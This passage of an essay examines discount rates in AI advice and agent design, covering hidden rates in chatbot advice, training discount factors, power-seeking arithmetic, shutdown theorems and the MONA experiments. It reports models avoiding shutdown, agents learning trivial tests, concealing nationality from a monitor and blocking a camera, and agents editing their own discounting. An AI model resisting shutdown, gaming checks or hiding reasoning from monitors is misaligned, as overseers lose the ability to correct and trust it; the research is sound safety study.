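None of the five values, as summarised there, includes a discount rate or mentions future generations. Flooding in 2100 is a foreseeable consequence of not building the barrier, but that doesn't settle how much the flooding should count. Worked examples could fill such a gap, but Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases.

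Not specifying a discount rate is defensible for personal advice, since no single rate would suit every user. It is harder to defend for public policy, where a model can't recommend anything without deciding how much weight to give later effects relative to earlier ones.

### Three ways to advise an official

The flood barrier is a good test because its net benefit changes sign between Stern's 1.4% and Nordhaus's 5.5%. If the barrier prevents a constant $4 million of damage a year for 100 years, after inflation, the damage prevented is worth

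4 × [1 − (1 + r)^(−100)]/r

in millions of dollars today.

| Discount rate | Value of damage prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | $215 million | +$115 million |
| 3% | $126 million | +$26 million |
| 5.5% | $72 million | −$28 million |
| 7% | $57 million | −$43 million |

The break-even rate is about 3.9%. A model could respond to the official's request by using the government's rate, showing several rates, or applying its own ethical view.

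Using the official rate keeps projects comparable. If a model judged the barrier at 1.4% while the ministry judged a hospital at 3%, the barrier would have an advantage unrelated to its merits. The government, unlike a model, is also answerable to voters for its rate. In Britain, the barrier has a net benefit of about $33 million under the declining schedule that Freeman and Groom proposed. In the United States, the official rates of 3% and 7% lead to opposite conclusions, so using the official rate doesn't settle the matter. An official rate also doesn't bind a journalist or a campaigner who asks the same chatbot whether the rate itself is fair.

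Showing several rates makes the disagreement visible, but whoever picks the range can influence the result. The barrier passes at every rate from 1% to 3% and fails at every rate from 4% to 7%. Reporting the break-even rate avoids this, because the official then only has to decide whether the right rate is above or below 3.9%.

A single break-even rate can mislead when a project has large costs at the end as well as the beginning. Suppose a power plant costs $32 million to build, brings $120 million of benefits in year 50 and costs $100 million to clean up in year 100. Its benefits outweigh its costs only at discount rates between about 0.45% and 1.85%. At higher rates the benefits come too late to justify building it, and at lower rates the clean-up costs too much. For a project like this, a model should show the whole range of rates at which the project is worthwhile.

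A model that applied its own ethical view might give future people's welfare full weight (ρ = 0). But the discount rate under the Ramsey rule also depends on η. With growth of 2% a year, the barrier has a net benefit of $72 million if η = 1 and a net loss of $2 million if η = 2, so two models that both set ρ to zero could give opposite advice.

There is also little reason yet to trust a model's moral view on this subject. Stories made GPT-4.1 far more likely to recommend future-focused charities but barely changed its stated support for future-focused positions. Askell and colleagues want Claude to show "professional reticence" about its opinions on contested political topics, which surely include the discount rate for climate policy.

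A reasonable answer to the official would give the result at the government's rate first, then the break-even rate and the main assumptions behind it. The model should give a moral opinion if the official asks for one, and label it as such. It should also mention anything the dollar figures leave out, such as deaths.

### One hidden rate across many users

A chatbot that applies a 5% discount rate without saying so can affect everyone who asks it for advice, while a human consultant who does the same affects only a few clients. Suppose 6,000 towns are considering flood barriers whose break-even rates are spread evenly from 1% to 7%. If every town follows a model that applies 3%, 4,000 of them build. If an update raises the model's implied rate to 5%, only 2,000 do. The update would reverse 2,000 decisions in the same direction, perhaps without anyone at the developer having thought about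 discounting. If each town hired its own consultant instead, some consultants would use rates that were too low and others rates that were too high, so their errors would partly cancel.

Askell and colleagues recognise the general problem. They compare Claude's replies to policies, because many people send similar messages, and suggest imagining a thousand different users sending each message. They also worry that Claude could make people's views more alike. Fulay and colleagues add that a widespread move to trustee-like systems could concentrate decision-making power in the companies that provide the models.

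An AI adviser's discount rate is a problem not only because it is uniform but also because it is hidden in the advice. A finance ministry imposes one rate on purpose, but it publishes the rate, so economists can argue with it. If the rate is wrong, a minister can change it and take responsibility. A hidden rate has none of these safeguards.

In personal advice, applying the same low discount rate to everyone would probably do the most damage to people with little money. They are more likely to have expensive debts or an urgent use for $1,000, so locking it in a pension for 30 years could leave them worse off.

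For public decisions, an adviser can disclose the discount rate in one sentence, such as "At 3% a year the barrier is worth $26 million more than it costs, and it breaks even at 3.9%." A saver would probably learn more from the outcomes themselves, $1,000 now or about $3,240 at 65, than from a percentage. Fulay and colleagues also think a system should tell users when it departs from what they say they want.

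A disclosed rate is useful only if the model applies it, and earlier experiments found models whose stated reasons didn't match their choices. An auditor could check by asking about the barrier many times in separate sessions and varying the yearly damage it prevents. A model that applies 3% should start to recommend building at about $3.2 million a year. If it starts only at $5.5 million, its advice implies a rate of about 5.5%, whatever rate it states. The auditor should repeat the test without asking the model to name a rate, because most people won't ask for one.

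## How patient an AI agent should be

An adviser's discount rate matters only if somebody takes the advice, whereas an agent (a system that pursues a goal over many steps) acts on its own discount rate. If the council put an agent in charge of waste disposal, the agent could open the landfill itself. It could also spend money now to strengthen its own position later.

### The training discount factor

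Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward at each step, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to a high total. The total is usually a discounted sum,

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …,

where γ is the training discount factor. If every reward is 1, the sum comes to 1/(1 − γ), which researchers call the effective horizon. A γ of 0.99 gives an effective horizon of 100 steps. This is not a cutoff, since a reward 100 steps away still has a weight of 0.37, but one 500 steps away has a weight of only 0.007.

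The discount factor γ applies per step, and a step can be a word, a chess move or a day's trading, so γ has no fixed meaning in years. Nor is it a moral judgment about future people. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot with a γ of 0.9 per reply, and raters reward each reply that gives full weight to people living in 50 years. The chatbot learns to give those people full weight despite the low γ. Another developer trains an agent with γ = 1 on a game that lasts ten moves. This developer discounts nothing, but events after the tenth move still have no effect on the training. Tannira and Bettencourt observe that researchers in this field mostly choose γ for computational convenience.

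Nearly all frameworks for training language models set the discount factor γ to 1, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). A response always ends, so the sum of rewards stays finite without discounting. Often the only reward comes at the end, for instance for a correct answer. With γ = 1, a long correct answer earns as much as a short one. With a γ of 0.99 per token, the reward for a correct answer of 1,000 tokens would shrink to about 0.00004 of its full value when discounted back to the first token.

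Some developers use a slightly lower γ when they estimate how much each token contributed, but leave the final reward undiscounted. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains this as a way to reduce noise. γ also varies with the training method. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) contrasts PPO, which typically uses a γ such as 0.99, with GRPO, a method from language-model training that implicitly uses a γ of 1.

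Researchers who lower γ for a language model usually want shorter answers. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends moving γ as far below 1 as possible without losing accuracy in training. *Learning When to Think* (2026) sets a separate discount for each mode of reasoning. In *GEM* (2025), Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned to find a hidden number between 1 and 50 from hints of "larger" or "smaller". With a lower γ, it learned to use fewer guesses, close to the five or six that repeated halving can take. Finishing a task in fewer steps has little to do with how the model would weigh a harm in 50 years.

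### Why patience favours gathering resources

Suppose an agent can pay 10 units of reward now for something that yields 1 unit at every later step, such as an extra server. The later gains are worth

γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ),

which exceeds 10 only if γ is above 10/11, or about 0.909. At γ = 0.9 the server is worth 9 units and the agent declines it. At 0.99 it is worth 99, and at 0.999 it is worth 999.

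The calculation is the same whatever the reward is for. Money, computing power, information and access to other people's accounts are useful for many goals, so patient agents with very different goals may all find them worth acquiring. Tannira and Bettencourt apply the calculation to an agent that can gather information by trying an unfamiliar option. The agent gives up something now, but it benefits at every later step if the option turns out to be good. Patience therefore encourages exploration as well as acquisition. Developers generally want some of both, but there is a danger that an agent will acquire control that nobody agreed to give it.

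The example assumes that the server lasts forever. With fewer than ten steps left, even an agent with γ = 1 would not buy it. The agent must also have a use for the extra reward. Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to show in 2021 that agents tend to avoid shutdown under most of the goals they could have. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that a result about most rearrangements of an agent's values is little help in predicting how a particular agent will behave. That seems right, because developers don't choose goals at random. The arithmetic shows how much a patient agent would give up for a useful resource, but whether the agent would take it against people's wishes depends on what else it values.

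### Patience and shutdown

Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the agent keeps running. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) shows how patience can give an agent a reason to interfere with its own off switch. Thornley imagines an agent whose goal is to discover facts. To be useful, it should at least prefer finding 101 facts at step 2 to finding 50 at step 1. Suppose someone will shut it down at step 2 unless it prevents this with the effort that would have found the 50 facts. If the agent doesn't care whether it runs for an extra step without discoveries before shutdown, it will give up the 50 facts, stay on and find the 101.

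With exponential discounting, the agent makes this trade whenever 101γ is greater than 50, which requires a γ of only about 0.495, or an effective horizon of two steps. At γ = 0.99, the agent would give up 99 facts to stay on. Moderate impatience therefore gives little protection when the agent loses little by resisting shutdown and benefits quickly.

Thornley's general theorem says that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice earlier to prevent or cause its shutdown later. An agent that expects to do badly by continuing would pay to be switched off. Besides patience, the theorem assumes:

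- Option set independence: the agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity, in the sense explained earlier.
- Pareto indifference: two histories are equally good if the agent achieves its goals equally well at every step and the button is pressed at the same time.

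The last assumption leaves out how the agent avoided shutdown, unless obedience already counts as one of its goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, makes a similar objection to another of Thornley's theorems. An agent asked to shut down learns that somebody thinks it may be about to do harm. If it gives weight to people's safety, or to their requests, it could then prefer to stop.

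Thornley worries that developers can't be confident of training such an agent. An agent that learns not to block the button might still hide its behaviour or talk people out of pressing it. Its aversion to interfering might also be too weak when the gains are unusually large. The two arguments are compatible, because a more patient agent would give up more to stay on, but a strong enough respect for requests could still outweigh its reasons to do so.

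Thorstad also examines a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar that depends directly on γ. They start from a reward function under which an agent would choose shutdown, then swap the reward for being shut down with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. If γ is high enough, shutdown is no longer the best choice. A patient agent will accept several unrewarding steps to reach a state it can revisit forever, but an impatient one may not. Their conclusion that agents will probably resist shutdown requires assuming that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that fits the situations seen in training. Thorstad finds this implausible, since a model that has learned not to steal one kind of snake is unlikely to steal another.

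Experiments so far have shown more about how models respond to instructions than about how patient they are. Thorstad describes a test in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and announced a shutdown partway through. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models to comply with shutdown requests reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

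### Training for a short horizon

Thornley suggests that developers could train impatient agents by discounting their reward. The extreme case is myopic training, where γ = 0 and only the reward for the current step counts. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combine this with an overseer who judges how useful each action will be in the long run. For each action, the agent maximises

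immediate reward + the overseer's approval.

The agent can still carry out a long plan, as long as the overseer approves of each step. But training never makes an action more likely because of a reward that arrived later. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which several actions together earn a high reward in a way the developer would reject.

In the first MONA experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. The overseer checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that its code could easily pass. Its measured reward was high, but the code did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the reward was lower and the code did better on the good tests.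 The two versions used identical rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the code influenced how the model learned to write tests.

The second experiment used loan applications. Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected it using only the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues had built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in its tone. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality did not catch it. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as a model can without using nationality. The monitor may not have caused the concealment, because the ordinarily trained model still hid nationality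 in a run where the researchers accidentally rewarded mentioning it.

The third experiment was a grid in which an agent earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 points per step. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. An agent that blocked the camera could push in a second box, which raised its score if it took fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents that optimised over a long horizon learned to block the camera, while the fully myopic agent with accurate approval pushed in only one box, as intended. When Farquhar and colleagues made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all.

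Farquhar and colleagues also prove that, in their causal model of the two methods, a MONA agent has no incentive to control anything after the current step. It still has an incentive to influence the overseer's approval, for example by making a bad action look good. The protection disappears if approval depends on what actually happens. When they based approval in the loan task on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model, the hidden use of nationality returned.

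An intermediate horizon isn't always a safe compromise. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which an agent looking one step ahead earns 91 and an agent looking two steps ahead earns −91, because the second agent chooses a path with a large loss just beyond its horizon. A hard limit on the horizon gives nearby rewards substantial weight and later ones none, whereas a low γ still gives every later reward some weight.

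### What a short horizon costs

An impatient agent is less useful. With γ = 0.9, it would refuse to pay 10 for a repair that saves 1 at every later step, even if the equipment will run for 1,000 steps. MONA can recover much of the lost foresight through the overseer's approval, and with a perfect overseer it would lose nothing. With human overseers, it will miss good plans that people don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it could have found AlphaGo's move 37, which looked like a mistake to expert Go players. In January 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, but agents were much less capable then.

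Other ways of making agents indifferent to shutdown also have drawbacks. Thorstad discusses work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents to collect coins efficiently in a game of any length without favouring longer or shorter games. Such an agent chooses at random between the available lengths. If a short game offers one coin and a long game offers 100, it averages about 50, while an ordinary agent chooses the long game and gets 100. With ten possible lengths and nearly all the coins in the longest, an agent choosing at random would average only about a tenth of them.

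A more serious problem for the public is that agents with short horizons give little weight to delayed harms. Suppose an agent can save 1 unit now by skipping maintenance, which will cause 200 units of damage 600 steps later. At γ = 0.99, the damage has a present value of only 0.48, so the agent skips the maintenance. Discounting that reduces an agent's incentive to seek power in the distant future therefore also reduces its incentive to prevent distant accidents.

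A short training horizon doesn't guarantee a short-sighted agent, either. Training rewards behaviour, and many goals can produce the same behaviour over a short period. An agent trained on one-day projects might learn to finish each day's work, or it might learn to make the project succeed however long that takes. The difference would show only on a longer project. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models trained to predict the next token can write coherent paragraphs, and that a model with a settled "character" may pursue reward hacks that its training never encouraged. Developers should therefore test a trained agent's patience directly. That patience can also change without further training, as when Mráz and Shenk steered Qwen3-32B's advice towards both more and less patience.

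### Agents that disagree with their later selves

So far, the agent has discounted exponentially, which means the passage of time alone gives it no reason to change its plan. An agent with another discount function may come to prefer a different plan just because time has passed. Strotz distinguished two ways of planning for this. A naive planner chooses the best plan by today's weights, assumes it will follow that plan, and reconsiders tomorrow. A sophisticated planner predicts its later choices and picks the best plan it will actually follow.

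*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives an example of an agent that receives rewards over three days. On day 1, the agent weights the three days' rewards 2, 1 and 2. On day 2, it weights the remaining two days' rewards 3 and 1.

| Plan | Rewards on days 1, 2 and 3 | Value on day 1 | Value of what remains on day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 4, 0, 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Continue, then take the reward on day 2 | 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
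| Continue, then wait for day 3 | 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

The naive planner continues because it expects to wait for day 3. On day 2 it takes the reward instead, which makes its plan worth 5 by its original weights. The sophisticated planner foresees this and stops at once, for a value of 8. If it could force its later self to wait, it would get 9, so it should be willing to sacrifice up to 1 unit of value for a way to do that.

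*Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (2008) treats an agent's successive selves as players in a game. If the first self cannot bind the later ones, the best it can do is choose a plan that no later self has reason to abandon. *Being serious about non-commitment* takes the same approach to hyperbolic and other non-exponential discount functions.

Lattimore and Hutter also prove exactly which weights avoid the conflict in every environment. If d(k, t) is the weight that the agent at time k gives to a reward at time t, then for each k there must be a constant α such that

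d(k, t) = α × d(1, t) for every t from k onwards.

The later self must preserve the ratios between the original weights, though it may multiply them all by the same number. A discount curve of any shape meets this condition if its weights are tied to calendar dates. Strotz's result that only an exponential curve works applies to the special case in which the curve restarts at every step.

A fixed deadline therefore passes the test, but a planning window that moves forward with the agent fails. Suppose an agent gives the present step and the next one equal weight and ignores everything later. It can collect a reward only once, and the reward is 1/2 now, 2/3 at the next step, 3/4 at the step after that, and so on. At every step it decides to collect at the next one, so it never collects anything. An exponential agent with γ = 0.9 waits two steps and takes 3/4. A sophisticated agent with the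 moving window could also collect a reward, by waiting one step and then taking 2/3 because it expects its next self to delay.

An agent whose hyperbolic discounting restarts at each decision has a reason to constrain its later choices. The hyperbolic chooser described earlier, with k = 0.2 per day, plans to wait for the $110 but will take the $100 when day 30 arrives. Today it values the later payment about $1 more than the earlier one, so it should be willing to pay up to that much now to rule out the earlier payment. A person might do this by putting money in a locked account, while a software agent might leave instructions for its next session, give up a permission, or edit the settings that determine how it chooses later.

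A hyperbolic agent that could freely edit its discounting would make its later selves keep today's weights on the future. This would make it far more patient over time. At first, it gives tomorrow 0.83 times as much weight as today, an effective horizon of six days. By day 1,000 on the same fixed curve, it gives the next day 0.999 times as much weight as the current one, a horizon of about 1,000 days. Hyperbolic impatience is therefore an unreliable safety measure for an agent that can modify itself. Such an agent would also have a reason to stop people from restarting its curve. An exponential agent has no such reason to edit its discounting, because its later selves already use the same ratios.

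### Four designs compared

The landfill and the server together make a useful test. Suppose each step is a year, and for simplicity, count the council's money in units of welfare. A good agent would refuse a landfill that saves 2 units now but causes 20 units of harm in year 50. It also wouldn't spend 10 units on a resource that gives it 1 unit a year, unless the council wanted it to have that resource.

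| Design | Value today of the harm in year 50 | Value today of the resource |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting of welfare, hazard of 0.1% a year | 19.0 | about 1,000 |
| Constant rate, γ = 0.95 a year | 1.5 | 19 |
| Fixed deadline after 8 years | 0 | 8 |
| Impartial evaluation with limited planning | 19.0, as judged by the evaluator | set by the evaluator's approval |

An agent that doesn't discount welfare but allows for explicit hazard rates refuses the landfill. It would also give up almost anything for lasting resources. This design is especially risky if the hazard includes the agent's own shutdown. Suppose an agent earns 1 unit per step and faces a 1% chance of shutdown at each step, so it expects to earn 100 units in total. Reducing that chance to 0.1% would raise the total to 1,000, so the agent would give up as many as 900 units for the protection. If it also discounted at γ = 0.99,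 the same protection would be worth only about 41 units. The hazard should be the chance that people won't be there to benefit, and outcomes should matter to the agent whether or not it survives.

A constant positive discount rate is simple and time consistent, and it limits how much the agent will give up for later influence. But no constant rate gets both choices right. The agent refuses the landfill only if γ is above about 0.955, and it declines the resource only if γ is below 0.909. Between those values it makes both mistakes. Lattimore and Hutter mention that a constant γ can represent a fixed chance of death at each step. That may describe the agent's own prospects, but it doesn't justify discounting the welfare of the people who will drink the town's water.

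A fixed deadline gives an agent no reason to acquire anything that would be useful only after it. For short, contained tasks, such as booking a trip, this is probably the best of the four designs. It fails in the landfill case, because a deadline early enough to make the resource unattractive would come long before the leak. The agent also has no reason to leave things in good order on its last day. If the operator keeps renewing the deadline, it becomes a moving window, and the problem of endless delay can return.

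The fourth design separates patience in judging consequences from patience in planning, which the other designs tie together. An evaluator judges the consequences of each proposed action with no pure time preference, while the agent optimises only that judgment and plans only a short way ahead. MONA is the closest existing method, although Farquhar and colleagues did not test it on welfare or on harms decades away. The evaluator can reject the landfill because of the leak and reject acquiring the resource because the agent should not own it, so neither decision depends on γ.

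This looks like the best design for an agent that makes public decisions, but it depends heavily on the evaluator. If the engineers overlook the leak, the agent has no incentive to find it, and may gain approval by playing it down. The council can't fix this by rewarding the agent for good results later, because that would bring back the incentive to manipulate them. It could ask independent engineers to look for delayed harms before each approval. It would also have to divide the work into steps small enough for the engineers to judge, since a capable agent might do serious damage in a single step.
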